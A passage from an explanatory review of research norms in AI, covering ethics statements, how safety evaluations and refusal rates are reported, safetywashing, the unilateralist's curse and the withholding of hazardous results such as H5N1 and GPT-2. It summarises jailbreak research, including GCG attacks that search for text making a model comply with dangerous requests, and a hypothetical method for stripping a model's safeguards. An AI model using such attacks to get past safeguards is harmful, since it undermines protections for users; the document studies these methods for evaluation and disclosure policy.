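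Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, editors can flag a language-processing paper for ethics review early on, and reviewers can flag it later. Anyone who flags a paper must give a reason. This rule would have helped NeurIPS in 2022, when more than 112 main-track papers were flagged without explanation and ethics reviewers had to guess what the problem was.

Some computer networking conferences require IRB approval for research involving users and also judge the ethics of papers themselves. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM accepted a study of internet censorship that had tested websites through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that reviewers struggle to enforce a norm that the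 field has not agreed on.

### Statements in music research

Researchers who use AI to analyse or generate music have tried both optional and compulsory ethics statements. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, examined the 133 papers at the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gives authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 papers (28%) included this page. Six of these reported only IRB approval, and two more did not discuss any ethical implications of the work. The other 29, or 22% of all the papers, had a real discussion of possible harm.

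At NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, 49 of 50 papers involving AI in 2024 and 2025 included the compulsory statement, but the statements contained little reflection. The instructions focused on funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most authors wrote a single paragraph on those subjects. Authors often discussed wider consequences elsewhere in the paper.

Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from a company. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of those statements mentioned possible copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at ISMIR. The researchers suspect that companies are reluctant to acknowledge the problem in print. The samples are small and the two groups contain different kinds of papers, but a company that trained a model on other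 people's recordings has an obvious legal reason not to mention infringement.

They want conferences to require a separate page for ethics, publish good examples and collect the statement a week before the paper. They criticise NeurIPS for moving the subject into a long checklist that "does not reach the readers". This is somewhat overstated for 2026, since accepted papers must include the checklist in the published file, but it comes after the references and appendices, where few readers are likely to look. The results from NIME also suggest that requiring a statement will not help much unless the instructions cover the right things.

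### Arguments over asking authors

Critics doubt that authors can foresee the effects of their work. A general method for training neural networks may end up in a hospital, a weapon or a shopping website, and its inventor has no special knowledge of any of them. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth". Those who had considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

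Authors cannot reliably predict what, for example, a police force will do with their method. This is a good reason to give them help with impact statements, but not to leave them out, because they often know the method's weaknesses better than anyone. They can explain when it fails or what someone would need to misuse it, which a sociologist cannot.

The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Authors choose which risks to mention, and their employers may prefer them to leave out any that could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. In 2020 about a third of NeurIPS papers had authors from both universities and companies, so this pressure could affect many academics. The evidence that companies suppress discussion of risks is mixed. Papers written entirely by company researchers opted out less often than purely academic ones (7% against 11%), but this comparison rests on only eight opt-outs.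 NeurIPS now asks reviewers to reward candour about harm, which should help if they do. A vague statement is still safer for an author who fears that a specific one will prompt a reviewer to flag the paper.

Critics also worry that routine impact statements can do harm. Readers may think that someone has dealt with the risks, and researchers may come to see ethics as one more form to fill in. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, and Ashurst and colleagues note that reading the statements can't reveal them.

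Defenders reply that even an imperfect requirement makes people think. The survey supports this for some authors, and the GPT-3 paper shows how much a well-staffed group could do with unlimited space. Luccioni and colleagues add that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as a reason. If so, the conference's example may have had more influence than its reviews, because an employer or university can question a project before the work is done.

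Ashurst and colleagues also argue that a single year was not a fair test. Authors had little warning and few examples, and some may have confused the requirement with the statements that funders use to learn about a project's benefits. Better guidance would probably have improved the content, but it is less certain that authors would have put in more effort, because good examples would not have changed the value of spending an extra hour on the statement. At ISMIR four years later, the average statement was again 169 words long, although those authors wrote theirs voluntarily and had far more examples to consult.

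Prunkl and colleagues suggest giving prizes for good impact statements and encouraging authors to cite them, which would reward the work in a form that committees already recognise. They also favour having reviewers assess the statements, but acknowledge that this would add to the load on an already strained review system. Reviewers would also need criteria, and it is easier to check whether an author tested a model for a particular dangerous behaviour and reported the result than to judge whether a prediction about society is right.

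## Reporting safety evaluations in research papers

A safety evaluation gives other researchers a result they can check, but its value to the author depends on whether it is the main subject of the paper. A researcher can earn a publication and citations from a paper about the evaluation, while an evaluation added to a paper about a new method may take much the same work and appear only as a table in the appendix.

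### The subject of a paper or an addition to one

Designing safety tests is now an established line of research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Researchers can submit new tests to NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, and those who use a test will normally cite the paper that introduced it.

A capability paper mainly claims that a new system or method performs better. A safety evaluation in such a paper brings its author much less credit than the method does, because reviewers score the paper on the method and later papers cite it for the method.

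There seems to be no published count of how many capability papers include any safety test. The closest evidence comes from research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Four dealt with robustness, safety evaluation or red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures. All four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none of the other six did. The sample is very small, Navaie coded the papers alone, and a paper on a model's inner workings may have nothing to attack. Still, the pattern is consistent with researchers testing for failures mainly when the test is their contribution.

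### What a good report contains

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and to judge how much the result depends on the author's choices.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and date of the test | The company may have updated the model since |
| Settings, including any standing instructions to the model | Small differences can change the result |
| Number of attempts per request | A model that refuses once may comply on the tenth attempt |
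| Scoring method, with some human checking | Automated scorers disagree and make mistakes |
| Number and source of requests, with a margin of error | Small or unusual samples mislead |
| Safeguards switched on during the test | A filter may block an answer that the model itself would give |
| Refusals of harmless requests | A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe |

Most of these items would fit in a paragraph. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, also asks authors to record whether they could reproduce the result after the company updated its model.

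An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on settings that a researcher might choose without much thought. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, repeatedly attacked the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GCG, a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a dangerous request. They varied only such settings, including the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. The attack succeeded on between 71% and 85% of requests, but on only 47% when they removed the system message, which contains the model's standing instructions.

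The number of attempts can change a result even more. If a model complies with a dangerous request one time in ten, the chance that it complies at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If an automated scorer wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as dangerous, an attack that tries 60 prompts has a 45% chance of at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues recommend that authors allow for these errors and check apparent successes by hand.

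Tests with and without safeguards measure different things. A test of a company's chatbot measures the model together with any filters around it, which is what most users encounter. Someone who downloads a model can remove the filters and retrain the model, so a test of a downloadable model should include those attacks.

Authors also have a stake in the result. A researcher who invents an attack wants a high success rate, a researcher who invents a defence wants a low one, and a company wants its product to look safe. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against treating either academic attack papers or companies' safety reports as an unbiased sample. Authors can reduce suspicion of bias by publishing their planned analysis before running the test, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

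### One model, several refusal rates

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 dangerous requests, 50 about weapons and 50 about illegal drugs. The model apologises and refuses in 70 cases. In another 15 it apologises but gives the dangerous information anyway. In 5 cases it agrees to help but gives useless instructions, and in the last 10 it gives useful ones.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Count every reply that contains an apology | 85% |
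| Count every reply that gives no useful dangerous help | 75% |
| Count only outright refusals | 70% |

An author could call any of these the refusal rate, and a simple program that looks for apologies would produce the highest.

The choice of requests also affects the refusal rate. Suppose the model outright refused 45 of 50 weapons requests and 25 of 50 drugs requests, for a total of 70. A second researcher who sends the same model 80 similar weapons requests and 20 similar drugs requests would expect 82 refusals. Results also vary by chance. With 70 refusals out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 79%, so a rival model that scores 78% may be no safer.

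A refusal rate also cannot show how often users will receive a harmful answer, because some requests are much commoner than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations to estimate how common each request was. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Although these rates are similar, the estimated frequencies were about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content. The calculation assumes that people word their requests much as the benchmark does. It also leaves out severity, which matters greatly for extremely rare requests that could help someone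 build a weapon.

### Audits of published evaluations

Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers sometimes use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 42% to 58%, but authors rarely report one. Beyer and colleagues also ran two popular automated scorers on 5,269,564 replies. The scorers' results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, enough to reverse many comparisons.

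Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail scores. With such scores, an offensive joke and instructions for making a poison may each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. About a third of the 210 stated which risks they left out.

None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-teaming study of its main claim. Even if the ten papers are representative, the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 28%. The measure is also harsh, since other researchers can seldom replicate a result before its authors publish it. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously.

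Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers against a proposed code of practice, and a second coder checked three of them. None of the eight had a structured list of uncertainties. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every research area, but in his figures it scored between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in three of the four areas. Both exercises show that the criteria can be applied, but neither is large enough to establish how common good practice is.

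*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. These were capability tests, but safety tests on old models have the same problem. Of the papers available in full text, 18.4% gave the date of the test. For reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% of full-text papers stated whether reasoning was on.

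Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, they had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors who record the date may be more careful about choosing a model, so the true gap could lie between these figures.

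By one estimate, slightly more than half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Safety researchers who generalize this way can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. A newer model may refuse dangerous requests more reliably than its predecessor but be able to provide more dangerous information when it does comply.

### Safetywashing

Even a careful report can mislead if the benchmark measures something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They tested how far common safety benchmarks were open to this misuse in three steps:

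1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They arranged them in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They calculated the first principal component, *PC*₁, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table.
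3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
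| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written attacks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

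For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore raise its score on them just by training a larger model. These figures describe models available in 2024, and the correlations may have changed since.

The choice of scoring formula can decide whether a benchmark tracks capability. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For yes-or-no questions that a model answers with confidence *c* and actual accuracy *a*, the score is

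(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, while the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model can therefore get a better (lower) score than another model despite being worse calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.16, while an overconfident model that is 99% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first part alone.

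Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens because readers assume that work by a well-known safety team concerns safety, companies want to appear responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. These explanations fit the incentives, but the correlations cannot show anyone's motives.

A property that correlates highly with general capability can still be valuable. If larger models avoid more misconceptions, users benefit. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will not go away as models improve. Another objection is that researchers can avoid the problem of correlation by comparing safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that people ignore such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. They report that Google DeepMind used a question-answering check to measure bias,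 although its creators had designed it as a point of comparison.

The test is also easy to misread. WMDP scores had a strong negative correlation with capability because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe, so it too largely measures capability, with the sign reversed. A company could improve its WMDP score by making its model worse at everything. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good. They use 0.4 as the limit for "low", but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.7.

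Later work has not settled how capability and safety are related. *EvalSafetyGap* audited a sample of only ten and could not determine whether more capable models were easier or harder to attack. Yu and colleagues add that a better score may not reduce harm proportionally, a problem that correlations with capability cannot reveal. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm people suffer.

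### What benchmark developers hear back

Developers get credit for publishing a benchmark but little for maintaining it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers often did not know whether anyone used their work. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. He had planned to improve it but lost the motivation.

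Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date, because companies may train new models on published prompts, which would make the test too easy. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to, citing the cost, the lack of reward and the difficulty of getting new data.

The industry developers did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own products. They relied on red-teaming, records of real conversations and user feedback, which they could update constantly. One developer suspected that companies published safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

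Li, Tang and colleagues recruited the five developers through professional contacts and social media, so other developers may have had better experiences. But the five accounts are consistent with how researchers earn credit. Publishing a benchmark adds a paper to a researcher's publication list, while releasing a corrected version two years later may not. Beyer and colleagues likewise say that shared software for safety testing fails partly because academics get too little recognition for maintaining it.

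### Who could insist on better reports

Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice, and conference organisers to write mandatory guidelines for each subfield. Specific guidelines would help, since a reviewer can see at once whether a paper gives the model version, a margin of error and the number of attempts. Judging whether the scorer works takes longer, but authors could be asked to check 100 replies by hand and report the scorer's errors. The main weakness is enforcement, because authors short of time can leave out this information as long as a "no" on the NeurIPS checklist rarely leads to rejection.

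A separate track for datasets and benchmarks rewards people who create tests. Researchers who write a capability paper don't benefit from it unless they submit their evaluation as a separate paper. The track could help more by counting major updates to old benchmarks as contributions, which would give developers a reason to maintain their benchmarks.

Reporting standards make omissions easier to spot, though they cannot make a weak test informative. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test language models. They want editors to enforce it, and funders to make it a condition of grants and pay for access to current models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a similar standard for companies' reports on whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Academic authors could use much of it too.

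Funders could pay for checking as well as demand it. Navaie suggests that they set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent safety claims. This would give researchers a career reason to check claims, and the original author would not have to bear the cost. The teams would check only a few claims, and funders would have to avoid choosing ones that are easy to refute.

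Beyer and colleagues present arguments against the stricter standards they propose, which would make research more expensive. With its usual settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times for a single harmful prompt, or 25.6 million times for 100 prompts, which a large company can afford more easily than a student can. Small tests also let researchers try ideas quickly, and they are good enough when an effect is large. Beyer and colleagues therefore suggest that benchmarks include a small official subset for early experiments, and that papers use the full set for their main claims.

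### Requiring a test from every author

If every paper had to include a safety test, many authors would probably put little effort into it, as happened with the 2020 impact statements, on which most surveyed authors spent less than two hours. Many theory papers have no model to test. Other authors could meet the rule by running 40 public prompts once each and using a program that counts apologies as refusals. If authors could choose their own benchmark, those with more capable models could pick one whose scores rise with capability and report a safety improvement without having done any work to make their models safer.

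Navaie proposes matching the requirements to a paper's claims. Exploratory papers would label their conjectures and list uncertainties, while papers claiming that a method prevents severe failures would need independent replication or adversarial testing. Conferences would check a random sample of accepted papers to deter superficial compliance. Most authors would avoid the stricter requirements, but the proposal covers only research that claims to advance alignment. The student whose adaptation method might remove a model's safeguards makes no such claim, so the rule would not apply to her paper, even though it needs a safety test more than most.

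A conference could instead require a test whenever authors release a model or a method for modifying one. The student could do a basic version in less than a month by using an existing public set of dangerous requests to compare the model's refusals before and after adaptation, without running an expensive attack. If refusals fell from 90 to 30 out of 100, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 82–95% and 21–40%, leaving little doubt that the method weakens the safeguards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, she would need nearly 700 requests for each version of the model, assuming separate samples.

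## Withholding hazardous results

Suppose the student runs that test and refusals fall from 90 to 30. She now has a hazardous result, and the safest course may be to keep the method to herself. Withholding hurts an author's career more than any other norm. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists who lost a race to publish still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, but a researcher who withholds a paper receives none and may also lose credit for being first.

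A researcher who finds a dangerous method and withholds it has the same publication list as one who found nothing. She could tell a hiring committee what she did, but its members would have to take her word for it or see the method. Even announcing that such a method exists could encourage others to look for it.

Institutions can further discourage researchers from withholding results. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, describes several ways this could happen. A funder may make a grant conditional on open publication. A conference may reject a paper because its authors withheld their training data. A talented young researcher may choose an employer that does not review risky work, because publishing everything is better for her career.

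### The unilateralist's curse

One group's restraint achieves little if another group publishes the same result. Suppose ten groups could each publish a hazardous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that none publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one does is 65%. If one group firmly decides to withhold, the chance that the result is published falls only to 61%. To bring it to 10%, all ten would have to cut their own chance of publishing to about 1%.

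Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. In their model, *N* agents each want to do something only if its true value to everyone, *V*, is positive. None of them knows *V*, so each estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is really negative, the probability that a given agent acts by mistake is

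*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. The probability that at least one agent acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of acting by mistake. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The group acts too often, even though every agent is well-meaning and unbiased, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

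The model leaves out scientists' desire for credit. Bostrom and colleagues point out that scientists win honours for being original and first, and suggest that the unilateralist's curse may be a greater risk in science now than ever before.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that agents share their information, raise their own standard for acting, or let the group decide. In one example, actions' true values and the errors in agents' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act whenever her estimate is above zero, but two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. Letting the group decide is less demanding because a researcher can still believe that publication is right, as long as she accepts a majority's decision against it. American microbiologists similarly agreed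 in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

### Where the model breaks down

The 65% figure depends on the ten groups deciding independently. Groups that read the same papers and consult the same advisers will tend to reach the same decision. If they always made the same decision, the chance of publication would stay at 10%. Shared opinions also weaken the case for deferring to a majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their view on a subject from one guru. A vote would count the guru's opinion many times.

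The model also assumes that agents never ask why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines what happens if they do. A group's decision matters only if every other group stays silent, and that silence suggests the others consider publication harmful, so the group should hesitate. But if every group always stayed silent for this reason, silence would reveal nothing about what they thought. In the resulting equilibrium, groups that favour publication publish only some of the time.

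Suppose there are 15 groups, each group's judgement is right 75% of the time, and the paper is as likely to be beneficial as harmful. A group that favours publication should then publish with a probability of about 15%. The formulas give these results:

| How the groups decide | Chance that a harmful paper appears | Chance that a beneficial paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost 0% |
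| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

A vote among the groups gives the best balance, but they would have to know about each other, and researchers with a hazardous result often don't.

Real people are usually too quick to act. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants often chose an option that looked only slightly better on their own information, even when others might know more. They were more restrained when few people could act and the participants knew the stakes were high, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. A machine learning researcher with dozens of unknown competitors probably feels less of that responsibility.

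Existing institutions can also limit the damage from one person's mistake. In an example from Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because drug development includes many later stages for detecting dangers. A preprint has no later stage at which somebody can stop it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he counted future AI as all three.

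One objection to deferring to the group comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. They reply that people may remember its successes better than its failures, and that past scholars were often so deferential that a push towards acting alone was useful.

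A researcher may also argue that withholding is pointless because somebody else will publish anyway. In the ten-group example, she would be right 61% of the time. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) says researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If all ten groups published because they expected another group to, the result would certainly come out.

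### The dispute over bird flu

The best-known attempt to withhold part of a scientific paper began in 2011. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

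The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board judged that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse. It recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that authorised researchers were to have access to the full papers.

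The board became involved very late, after Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over the journals. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was also no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of possible misuse.

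In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that board members had come to see the research as less dangerous than it first seemed. They had also found no good way to send the missing details to people abroad who needed them. Ken Berns, a board member, said no agency was "willing to take it on". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

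Both scientists were delayed by a few months but still received credit for their work. Redaction failed partly because no system for sharing the withheld details existed when the papers arrived, and a few months was too little time to create one.

Flu researchers had more success with a voluntary pause. In January 2012, a group of 40 began a planned 60-day suspension of this kind of experiment, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how the moratorium lasted a year. Pausing together probably made it easier, because nobody had to fear losing a race to another member of the group.

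### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Computer security researchers routinely withhold dangerous details because they only have to do so temporarily. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and publishes after a repair or a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

A researcher who reports a security flaw to the company responsible can get credit in several ways. The dated report helps show that she found it first. The company often names her when it announces the repair, and some companies pay a reward. She can then present the details at a security conference. In 2017 several teams independently discovered the processor flaws known as Meltdown and Spectre. They kept quiet while manufacturers prepared repairs, and shared the credit when the flaws became public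 in January 2018.

The fixed period also puts pressure on the owner, who knows the details will come out. If finders had to stay silent forever, the owner could ignore them, and finders would have no career reason to look for flaws.

AI researchers can report a hazardous result to somebody who is able to fix the problem, if there is such a person. For example, someone who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can tell the company that runs the chatbot. But as the Partnership on AI points out, no company is responsible for the human visual system, which realistic fake videos exploit. A researcher could warn groups working on detection, but anybody can claim to be doing that, and checking takes time. She might also have to reveal that the technique exists in order to find the right people.

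### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI tried to adapt coordinated disclosure to a language model. It published a paper on GPT-2, which could write plausible passages of text, but withheld the largest version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. This was a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps and checks for misuse between them. OpenAI called it "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. It released the largest version in November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

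Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers but called them a reason for openness, because researchers needed access to develop defences. A team at the University of Washington built a fake news generator called Grover, also to develop defences. The team published its code at once but for several months gave the larger models only to researchers who asked by email.

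Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 and published their version in August 2019. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also complained that OpenAI delayed publication much longer than computer security researchers, who often wait about a month.

OpenAI lost little credit by delaying the release of GPT-2, because it published its paper at the start. The students became known for undoing the restriction, so breaking restraint also brought recognition. It is unclear whether the delay was worthwhile. The lack of visible misuse may mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that misuse of generated text is hard to detect. The episode shows that a delay may last only about six months once other groups know that a method works and can afford the computing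 power.

### Whether openness helps defenders

Supporters of openness argue that people cannot defend themselves against a method they do not know about. Outside researchers also catch errors that a small group would miss, including errors about how dangerous something is. Secrecy leaves a powerful method in the hands of the few organisations that already have it, and makes it harder for the public to hold them to account. The Partnership on AI thinks full publication is probably the responsible choice in most cases. It also warns that a company may present commercial secrecy as caution.

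Shevlane and Dafoe accept that openness has wide benefits, but focus on the narrower question of whether publishing a result causes more misuse than it prevents. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise, so it makes the most difference to people who can apply a method but could not have invented it. Who benefits also depends on what the author releases. A new insight mainly helps experts, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

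Publication helps defenders if they do not already know of the danger, can find a remedy, and can get people to adopt it. Most software flaws meet these conditions. Programmers can often fix them completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Physical systems are harder to repair. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that the only fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which many building owners would have found expensive.

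Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the problem with master keys because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. People cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detected fake voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes raise false alarms.

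Detection can also become an arms race. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. The main defenders may also learn little from publication. A large technology company employs many AI researchers who could discover a method themselves, whereas a small-time fraudster could not.

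"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publication would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. The paper offers a framework and examples but doesn't measure how often this happens. Some AI flaws resemble software flaws, so the type of result may matter more than whether it involves AI.

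| Hazardous result | Who could fix the problem | Whether the fix reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in common software | The software's maker | Mostly, through updates |
| Way around a hosted chatbot's safeguards | The company that runs it | Yes |
| Method for removing a downloadable model's safeguards | Its developer, in later versions only | No, people keep the old copies |
| Convincing artificial voices | No single organisation | No |

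Coordinated disclosure suits the problems in the first two rows. The student's method belongs in the third row, because people could use it on models they have already downloaded, no matter how long she waited to publish. A delay would at most give others time to prepare.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

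1. Researchers should explain their paper's contribution and motivation, discuss its possible consequences, and report how much computing power they used.
2. Researchers should make such discussions a normal part of their work, for instance through seminars.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a project can still change.
4. Research leaders should commend people who identify risks.
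5. Conferences and journals should have reviewers assess how thoroughly authors discuss consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review for risky papers, with experts from several fields. It could lead to redaction, staged release or restricted access to code.

Reporting computing power helps readers judge what an attacker would need to copy the work. Reviewing risks separately from the rest of the paper protects candid authors. If the same reviewers rewarded a full account of the dangers and then rejected the paper because of it, authors would learn to leave out the worst ones. The Partnership expected its advice to create some bad incentives. It asked authors with larger contributions for more discussion, which gives them a reason to understate those contributions. A detailed list of possible misuses could also give malicious readers ideas.

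The NeurIPS checklist and ethics review cover much of what the Partnership wanted from authors and conferences. But NeurIPS began its ethics review in 2020 and announced the checklist in March 2021, two months before the Partnership's white paper, so they are not evidence of the paper's influence. The Partnership cited the 2020 impact statements and the checklist as earlier steps in the same direction.

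It is harder to tell whether laboratories followed the advice to research leaders. Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews, but they cited NeurIPS as a reason. Of the recommended steps, commending people who identify risks would help their careers most, but a manager's praise leaves no public record, so another employer may never hear of it.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) had sent the Partnership its own proposals, including extra pages for authors and a network of peers, after holding two public consultations with it. The institute also considered the risk that strict norms might create a "black market" for AI research. This worry is reasonable because an author who dislikes a conference's decision can still post the paper as a preprint.

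### Current rules at NeurIPS and MLCommons

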